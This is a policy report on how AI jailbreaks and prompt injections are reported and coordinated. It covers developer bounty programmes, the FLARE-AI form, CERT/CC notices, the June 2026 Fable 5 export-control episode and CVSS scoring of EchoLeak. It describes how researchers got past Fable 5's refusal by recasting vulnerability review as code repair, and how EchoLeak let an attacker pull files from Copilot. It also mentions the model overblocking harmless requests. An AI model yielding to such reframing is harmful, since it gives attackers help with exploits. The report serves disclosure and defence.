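- the scoring rules, who or what applied them, and how many answers a person checked

A public report may have to leave out some of the details needed to reproduce a vulnerability. Owiredu-Ashley published the code, scores and judges' reasoning but withheld the attack prompts, so other researchers can check the scoring but can't repeat the attacks. A private report to the developer can include the prompts.

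Even a complete report won't help an outsider reproduce a vulnerability if the version that failed is no longer available. Developers could keep the exact combination of model, system prompt and classifiers until the embargo ends, and give it its own version number. The reporter could then run the same prompts on the old and new versions to see whether the fix caused any change in the results. Anthropic has already allowed this kind of comparison. It says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June update.

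Developers could also use their logs to confirm which model answered a request and which safeguard intervened. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. That is shorter than a 90-day embargo, so Anthropic would need to keep the records connected with a report for longer. Keeping logs can also deter testers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want Anthropic to retain its private questions.

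A separate test environment could let researchers repeat an attack many times without risking their accounts, and switch individual safeguards on and off to find the one that failed. It would also help an attacker posing as a researcher. Developers could reduce that risk by opening the environment only to people whose reports have been confirmed, limiting the number of queries, and closing it once the reporter has checked the fix.

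## Where reports go and who passes them on

A researcher who has written up a reproducible jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini usually needs to tell Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately, because recipients do not share reports by default, as Longpre and colleagues found in their work on FLARE-AI. Each company has several reporting channels, and their main bounty programmes do not pay for jailbreaks.

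### The developers' own channels

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days if it concerns an infrastructure or code bug that its public bounty covers. It pays only once for several vulnerabilities that share a cause. It may choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks, but researchers have to apply first. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed information about biological threats. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with the classifiers currently in use. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Researchers must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic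 has already fixed.

Other people can report universal jailbreaks for biology through a public form, according to Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and it takes reports of any other jailbreak by email.

These programmes have different rules on warning other companies. The public bounty lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. The biology programme's published terms contain no such exception, so a participant whose jailbreak also worked on ChatGPT would apparently need Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI.

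OpenAI runs its security bounty on the platform Bugcrowd. It raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced a further rise to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to the technology reporter Tom Quinn. It covers agents hijacked by hidden instructions, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans.

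OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks such as one that makes a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix it. Staff from the safety and security bounties sort reports together and can move them between the two programs, so a researcher who picks the wrong one loses little.

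In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty on a single model into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for universal jailbreaks in biology to $50,000. The jailbreak has to defeat a test OpenAI sets in advance, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Any user can report other harmful answers through a content form. Longpre and colleagues found no process for passing those reports to other organisations or making them public.

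OpenAI (2025) also issues CVE numbers for technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products. To qualify, a vulnerability must threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. A jailbreak that only produces a harmful answer would not obviously meet that test.

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports from its older programme for product abuse to a dedicated one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the highest base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000. By then Google had paid out more than $430,000 for reports about AI products. The reward depends partly on the product. SecurityWeek reported that reports of ways to steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 for flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 for others.

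Under Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed something in the victim's account, but a jailbreak did not, because it produced bad content only in the user's own session. The newer programme also sends content violations to separate channels, according to Longpre and colleagues.

The researcher in the example therefore has to report the same jailbreak to three companies, each with its own rules. The researcher is unlikely to get a reward unless the jailbreak fits one of the special programmes.

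Developers have a practical reason to keep bounties narrow, since paid programmes attract reports that nobody has checked. Google has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software, which is separate from its AI programme. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic's bounty rules let it close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. Paying for every jailbreak would probably make the problem worse, because software can keep generating variants of one prompt.

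### What other AI companies accept

Many AI companies have no reporting channel. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists by the market analyst Gartner. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, on the web and in the standard file that many websites use for security contacts.

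The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies that supply models did better, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% having no channel.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope:

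| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept a flaw more readily when their policy describes it by the security rule it breaks, such as the rule that one customer can't read another's data, than when the policy describes it by the technique used or the offensive text that results. A researcher whose jailbreak also exposes someone's data should therefore describe the data exposure first.

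Eight companies justified exclusions by saying the security impact was too small or nobody had demonstrated it. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the flaw could not be reproduced reliably. OpenAI argued that such problems were not separate bugs it could fix directly. The last two reasons are somewhat persuasive for a single odd answer, but less so for a universal jailbreak that works on most attempts.

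Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional bugs of equal severity. Nine generally paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less. No bounty paid more for an AI flaw than its maximum for a conventional bug.

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. For example, the code editor Cursor fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI. Piao and colleagues could not see the terms of ten private bounties. Their figures therefore measure what companies tell researchers publicly, which matters most to someone deciding whether to report.

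If a travel company builds a chatbot on someone else's model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the cause may lie in the model, which the travel company cannot change. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or say publicly which models they use, so that researchers can report to the developer themselves.

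Researchers can also report to an outside bounty program. Mozilla's 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of models from several companies and coordinates with those affected. Its exclusions vary by model. For example, it does not accept Claude for Chrome jailbreaks about illicit substances.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems to find out why AI flaws go unreported. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the others to security coordinators, incident databases, Mozilla and the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The team recorded what each system accepts, which details it requires and what happens to a report afterwards.

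Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were academics (14) and people from AI developers (nine). Security researchers tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The existing forms differ greatly in length, from seven fields to 53:

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Allows anonymity | Has a process for sharing reports |
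|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems. Researchers often did not know that the reporting channels existed, and those who did could not easily find out whether they could stay anonymous or publish later. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymity, and nine offer a route to publication. Researchers also struggled to tell what was in scope, and organisations sorted flaws into incompatible categories.

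The forms often left out details needed to reproduce a flaw, such as which product the tester had used to access the model. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finding was already public or soon would be, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first. Recipients wanted detailed forms, but adding questions conflicts with reporters' preference for short ones.

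Eight systems have a process for coordinating with other organisations, but the team saw little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only the AI Incident Database's form included guidance on child sexual abuse material.

### FLARE-AI, from classification to routing

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a researcher can write one report and send it to many recipients. The form accepts every kind of flaw. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and the reporter sees only the relevant ones.

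The researcher with the jailbreak would first answer the form's three sorting questions, on harm, misuse and child sexual abuse material. If the report involved child sexual abuse material, the process would end there. This jailbreak has not yet caused harm but could be misused, so it counts as a vulnerability, and the form adds questions about what an attacker would need.

Next the researcher names the affected products and versions, or marks them as unknown, and can leave contact details. The software shows links to the usage policies of those products. The researcher then describes the flaw and its effects, with steps to reproduce it and any evidence. There are separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, because some flaws, such as flattery by a chatbot, seem minor for one user but serious across millions. The researcher can also state any plans to publish.

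In FLARE-AI's eighth and last step, the researcher downloads the report or sends it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the earlier answers. It writes the report in a structured format that other programs can read, and can convert it into the formats that CERT/CC and others use. By default, it keeps no copy of the report on its servers.

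This would save the researcher from filling in three or more forms. People would still need to use judgement, as the project's own sample report shows. The sample classifies Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack as having already caused real-world harm, even though they ran it with OpenAI's permission. It also lists only OpenAI as the affected developer, although Google changed its API too. If a reporter names only the company whose model they tested, automatic routing may miss other affected developers.

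The trial sessions helped the team remove confusing terms and add missing options. They did not show whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. This is encouraging, but a developer can still ignore reports that its system accepts automatically.

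Easier reporting could also add to the flood of reports that made Google pause its open-source programme. Security researchers warned the team that people might report the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested using software to group reports by meaning. Without something like this, letting people send a report to dozens of recipients with one click would multiply the work of sorting reports.

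### When one flaw affects many developers

A flaw shared by several companies' models is harder to handle than several separate flaws. If one company or the researcher publishes the flaw before the others have fixed it, the others' customers are exposed. The researcher may not have tested every model that could be affected, and the makers of many products don't disclose which model they use.

CERT/CC, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, has also published notices on jailbreaks. The simpler case involved only one company, OpenAI. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a ChatGPT jailbreak that its staff reproduced several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating usage policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC told OpenAI in December 2024 and reported in January 2025 that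 the company had mitigated the problem.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight companies' products and another that worked on seven of the same eight, with almost identical wording each time. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own but thought the number of affected products raised the risk.

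CERT/CC gave the companies different amounts of notice before it published on 25 April. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication; Meta on 18 March; and X on 8 April, 17 days before publication. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected products, but the notice's list of companies and their responses does not include Microsoft.

Readers can learn little from the responses about what was fixed. According to the notice, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes a statement from only DeepSeek. DeepSeek considered the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. Its official status for the first jailbreak is "not affected", even though the notice describes its product as affected. The status of the other six companies is "unknown". Users also had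 no fixed version to look for, as they could with ordinary software.

Even so, CERT/CC got the finding to seven competing companies, which the finders might have struggled to do alone. It had no power to make them reply.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a dedicated centre for flaws it calls "universally transferable". Longpre and Appel describe how this AI Disclosure Coordination Center would work. Researchers would send it standard reports, and it would pass them to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including model developers, the companies that supply training data, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and help settle requests for more time.

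The centre would do more than FLARE-AI, which delivers a report but leaves the researcher to handle the follow-up. Its staff could check which other models have the flaw and give every company the same notice. It would need money, technical staff and enough access to test many models. It would also depend on developers to reveal which products use their models, or to pass warnings on to the makers of those products.

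### Leaks, liability and competition

A centre that held unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any system that gathers flaw reports in one place. The risk is especially serious for jailbreaks because a reproducible report contains the working prompt, which a thief could use at once, whereas a report on one software bug may describe only part of an attack.

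FLARE-AI reduces the risk by leaving storage to the recipients. It is also designed to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. A centre could similarly start by telling most companies only which models seem to be affected, and send the prompt to those that need it for a fix. But it could hardly manage an embargo without storing reports, and each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks.

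Reporters also worry about legal liability, since a detailed report may prove that they broke a company's terms. Experts who saw an early version of FLARE-AI objected to the label "policy violations" because it seemed like a request for reporters to admit wrongdoing. The team changed it to "potential policy violations" and made contact details optional. A developer could still find the reporter's account in its logs, so researchers would need a safe harbor from every company that receives the report.

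Companies may have legal worries of their own, because a report creates a record of when they learned about a flaw, which could count against them if someone is later harmed. A cautious company therefore has a reason to prefer vague reports, although refusing all reports would look worse.

Competition discourages developers from sharing reports with each other. A company that warns a rival helps improve the rival's product and may reveal how its own safeguards work. Longpre and colleagues suspect that competitive incentives leave some systems vulnerable when a researcher reports to only one developer. This is a good argument for a neutral intermediary, which would spare developers from dealing directly with rivals. An intermediary could still favour large companies, which can more easily afford to connect their systems to automated reports.

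### Governments as recipients

The laws in force in December 2026 mainly require developers to report incidents, so they usually do not cover a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, which in practice also delays the Article 73 duty.

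California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include certain thefts of model weights and losses of control that lead to injury or death. The law also gives the public a way to report them. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not apply until January 2027.

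The researcher in the example would have no duty under these laws. If the jailbreak had already led to serious harm, the developer might have to report the incident, and the researcher could also alert the Californian office. FLARE-AI does not format reports as regulators such as the AI Office require, but some of its recipients can forward them to the authorities.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, but an executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige researchers or AI companies to submit reports. The clearinghouse could do part of the work proposed for the disclosure centre, but only if it accepts reports of harmful model behaviour as well as software bugs and passes each report to all the affected developers.

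## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after that executive order, a jailbreak report led the US government to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. The jailbreak got past those safeguards. The people who found it worked for Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

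### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The US administration and the UK AI Security Institute had already reviewed Fable 5. Politico reported, citing a person close to Anthropic, that in several conversations the government raised no objection to the release (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials had also approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security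 Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had first mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. The sources said Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Politico's source said instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

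Nolan (2026) pointed out in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. In its public statement, Amazon did not defend the finding or support the ban.

White House officials asked the NSA to review the jailbreak. The agency replied that it thought someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday 12 June, after several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic received the letter imposing them at 5:21 p.m. and had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

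The order barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. American export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government wanted this all along, according to Scientific American.

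### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

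The researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it wrote patches when the researchers presented the same job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the patches.

On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris had not mentioned an exploit, but the two accounts may describe the same output, because a script that checks a patch often has to trigger the bug. Anthropic had not mentioned an exploit on 12 June either, when its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

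Fable 5 had refused one wording of the task and accepted another, so the technique got past a safeguard and counts as a jailbreak on the usual definition. Moussouris objected to calling it a bypass. In her view, finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day, and the most valuable thing a model can do for them. But the technique could also help an attacker. Kahn (2026) explained in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so someone could submit another organisation's code for "repair" and learn where it is weak.

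### How much help the jailbreak gave

Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. An attacker who wanted these particular results would therefore have had no reason to jailbreak Fable 5.

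This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. Models may find published vulnerabilities easily because descriptions of them appear in the training data, and planted vulnerabilities can be simple. A better test would have applied the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement does not describe such a test.

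Officials made the much stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, the comparison with weaker models would be irrelevant. But the officials did not name the other five companies or describe what they had found. Moussouris's description of Amazon's report does not support the claim. Mythos had become known for finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into a complete attack on its own, and she describes nothing close to that.

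The government's experts seem to have reached different conclusions. CAISI, the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, tested both the original safeguards and their replacements, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". According to unnamed sources, the NSA believed that someone could remove the original safeguards. Both agencies could be right, since a safeguard can stop almost every attack and still have a weakness. Because the public has only these second-hand accounts, outsiders can't check what either agency tested. Still, CAISI's reported praise for the original safeguards is awkward for the Commerce Department, which ordered the model withdrawn while they were in place.

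### What each side says happened on 12 June

The officials' case begins with Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. White House officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of the company's technology to a nuclear bomb. Two days after Fable 5 came out, a company that both sides trusted reported a way to bypass its safeguards, and the NSA confirmed it. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

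According to the officials, Amodei then argued that the bypass was narrow and would not commit to withdrawing the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw Fable 5. Sacks added that Anthropic had always said safety must come first, but that this time it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

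Anthropic says it had too little time and information. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The letter that followed gave no specifics either. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence and had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, so it was still not certain which jailbreak the government meant.

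Anthropic also argued that the government was applying a standard that no developer could meet. When it launched Fable 5, it had said that people would find some jailbreaks. It planned to keep them narrow or expensive to produce, and to watch for misuse. Anthropic wrote that developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

These accounts conflict less on timing than they seem to. Anthropic says the deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. Amodei took part in three calls that day, so there could have been both a short deadline and hours of talks. The accounts of when the talks began are harder to reconcile. One official told Axios that they took place "early Friday", but a person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei around noon. Officials also said Amodei was unavailable because of a wellness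 retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

The disagreement over whether Anthropic refused to act is more important. Sacks says it did, while a source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information and promised nothing. It would be reasonable for an official who believed an attack was possible at any moment to call that a refusal, and for a company that had seen no evidence of a serious threat to call it a request for evidence. Most of the people describing these calls were anonymous and had a stake in the outcome, and no recording or transcript has settled the matter.

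Another explanation is that the government was worried about China. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan described the suspicion as being that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. The difference matters because stolen access to Mythos would not have required bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in these conversations. If attackers were using the jailbreak, officials had a much better reason to hurry, but they have not publicly shown any evidence of such use.

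### The security experts' objections

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June, including people from Nvidia, Google and Adobe, according to Kahn. The signers argued that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and said they already used other models for the same work. They believed that taking the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving would make the country less safe. They also thought Fable 5's safeguards were, if anything, too strict. Security workers had joked on launch day about how many harmless requests the model blocked.

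Most signers had not read Amazon's report, so they could not judge the jailbreak itself. Their letter is better evidence about what defenders need and what other models can do. Moussouris had read the report, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer. Her involvement may have made things worse in Washington. According to Kahn, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat".

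Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that rival products did not pose the same national security risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. This explains why the order did not cover OpenAI's models. But that reasoning holds only if the jailbreak gave users abilities at that level. If it exposed only what GPT-5.5 could already do, an attacker gained little from the underlying model being more powerful.

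Other critics focused on the process. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on leading models may sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the relevant powers for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

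### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. The first talks ended two days later without agreement. Herrera and Nolan reported that, according to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The Commerce Department led the technical discussions. The national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source thought this was far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally involve.

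On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. By the next day, several agencies had decided Fable 5 was safe to release, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

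According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic did not state in its announcement what standard the model had to meet. The government evidently accepted imperfect protection, because the new classifier still occasionally misses Amazon's technique. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that this had happened.

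### A different route from coordinated disclosure

| | Usual practice for software | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The vendor or a coordinator | Apparently Anthropic, then the White House by 11 June |
| Who checks the claim | The vendor, sometimes with a coordinator | Anthropic, Moussouris, the NSA and later CAISI |
| Time allowed | Often 45 or 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw | 90 minutes to withdraw the models, by Anthropic's account |
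| Protection until the fix | Secrecy about the details | Withdrawal of both models |
| Who bears the cost | The vendor, and users who stay exposed until they install the patch | Anthropic, and every customer who lost access |

Amazon may have followed the usual rules at first. Herrera and Nolan wrote that it promptly notified Anthropic, although Kahn had reported three days earlier that the timing was unclear. Jassy then took the unusual step of telling Bessent. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass on a report and suggest a publication date, but it can't order a vendor to withdraw a product. The government could, and it had not agreed with Anthropic on how to judge a jailbreak.

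Anthropic could switch off a hosted model for everyone within hours, which also gave the government an option it rarely has with ordinary software. Nobody can quickly remove a vulnerable program from millions of computers, so secrecy and a patch are usually the best protection. Being able to withdraw a model makes a short deadline more reasonable when the danger is severe and immediate, because people are protected while the developer works on a repair. It also makes a mistaken warning far more harmful. Fable 5's users lost the whole model, including for many uses unrelated to cybersecurity. Mythos 5's users, who were mostly defenders, lost theirs too. The MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

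Withdrawing Fable 5 also reduced the need for secrecy, because nobody could use the jailbreak on the model while it was offline. Anthropic described the technique in general terms on the evening of the shutdown, and Moussouris published the wording three days later. Publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would normally break an embargo.

Anthropic had the new classifier ready and approved 18 days after the order, which suggests that an ordinary 90-day embargo would have given it enough time. Whether Fable 5 should have stayed online in the meantime still depends on how far the jailbreak reached. A middle course, similar to Project Zero's seven-day limit, would have been to give Anthropic the evidence at once and a few days to respond, with withdrawal to follow if it did nothing.

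The episode may also discourage future reports. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may also hesitate to report it. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Jassy may have meant only to pass on a warning, but anyone in the same position now knows that a call to the White House can shut down the partner's product.

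### What Anthropic promised afterwards

When the controls ended, Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which became the CJS scale, so that companies and governments could agree on which are urgent.

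Anthropic also promised the government that before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and provide staff to help with the tests. It promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the relevant agencies and let them test the new protections. It also agreed to share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them and to take part in the clearinghouse set up by the June order.

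Constant monitoring would probably have made little difference in June, because Amazon's report seems to have reached Anthropic quickly. Faster notice to the government could have helped more, because officials might then have received the finding from Anthropic, along with its tests of weaker models, before they heard about it from Jassy. But Anthropic promised to notify the government only of "significant" jailbreaks and set no deadline. It considered Amazon's finding minor, so it might not have reported it.

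## Rating how serious a vulnerability is

In June, Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, while White House officials thought it justified taking two models off the market. They had no common scale for comparing those judgements. A severity score helps a company decide which vulnerability to fix first, how much to pay the finder, and whether to warn other companies or the government before a fix is ready.

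Software companies mostly rate vulnerabilities with CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10 that *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard. People still assign these scores by hand, and the paper cites evidence that about half of real attacks happen before anyone has published a score.

### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVSS score

EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could use it to extract chat histories, documents and SharePoint files without the victim doing anything, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Field Effect reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

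CVSS version 3.1 scores a vulnerability from the answers to eight questions. Four are about how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over a network and whether the victim has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls scope. The last three are about the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability, each rated none, low or high.

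Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) answered differently, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows:

| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack (four questions) | Easiest answer to each | Easiest answer to each |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
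| Score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

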